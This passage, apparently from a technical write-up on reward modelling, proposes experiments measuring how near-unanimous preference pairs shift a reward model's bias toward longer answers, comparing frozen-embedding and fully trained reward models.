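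Varying the number of lopsided comparisons would show how large their effect is. If length were the model's only feature, its preference between longer and shorter answers would reverse at about ten 55% pairs for each opposing 99% pair. A model that can also recognise truncated or incorrect answers should be much less affected, so the experiment should compare a linear reward on a frozen embedding with a reward model whose embedding is also trained.

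The experimenters could also test whether near-unanimity itself matters by replacing the 99% pairs with 80% pairs that have the same differences in length. The pull at zero gap would fall from 0.49 to 0.30 per vote, so most of the effect should remain where the model can't fit the pairs. If the effect instead shrank by about 70%, in proportion to the drop in log-odds from 4.60 to 1.39, the bounded-pull account would be wrong for that model.
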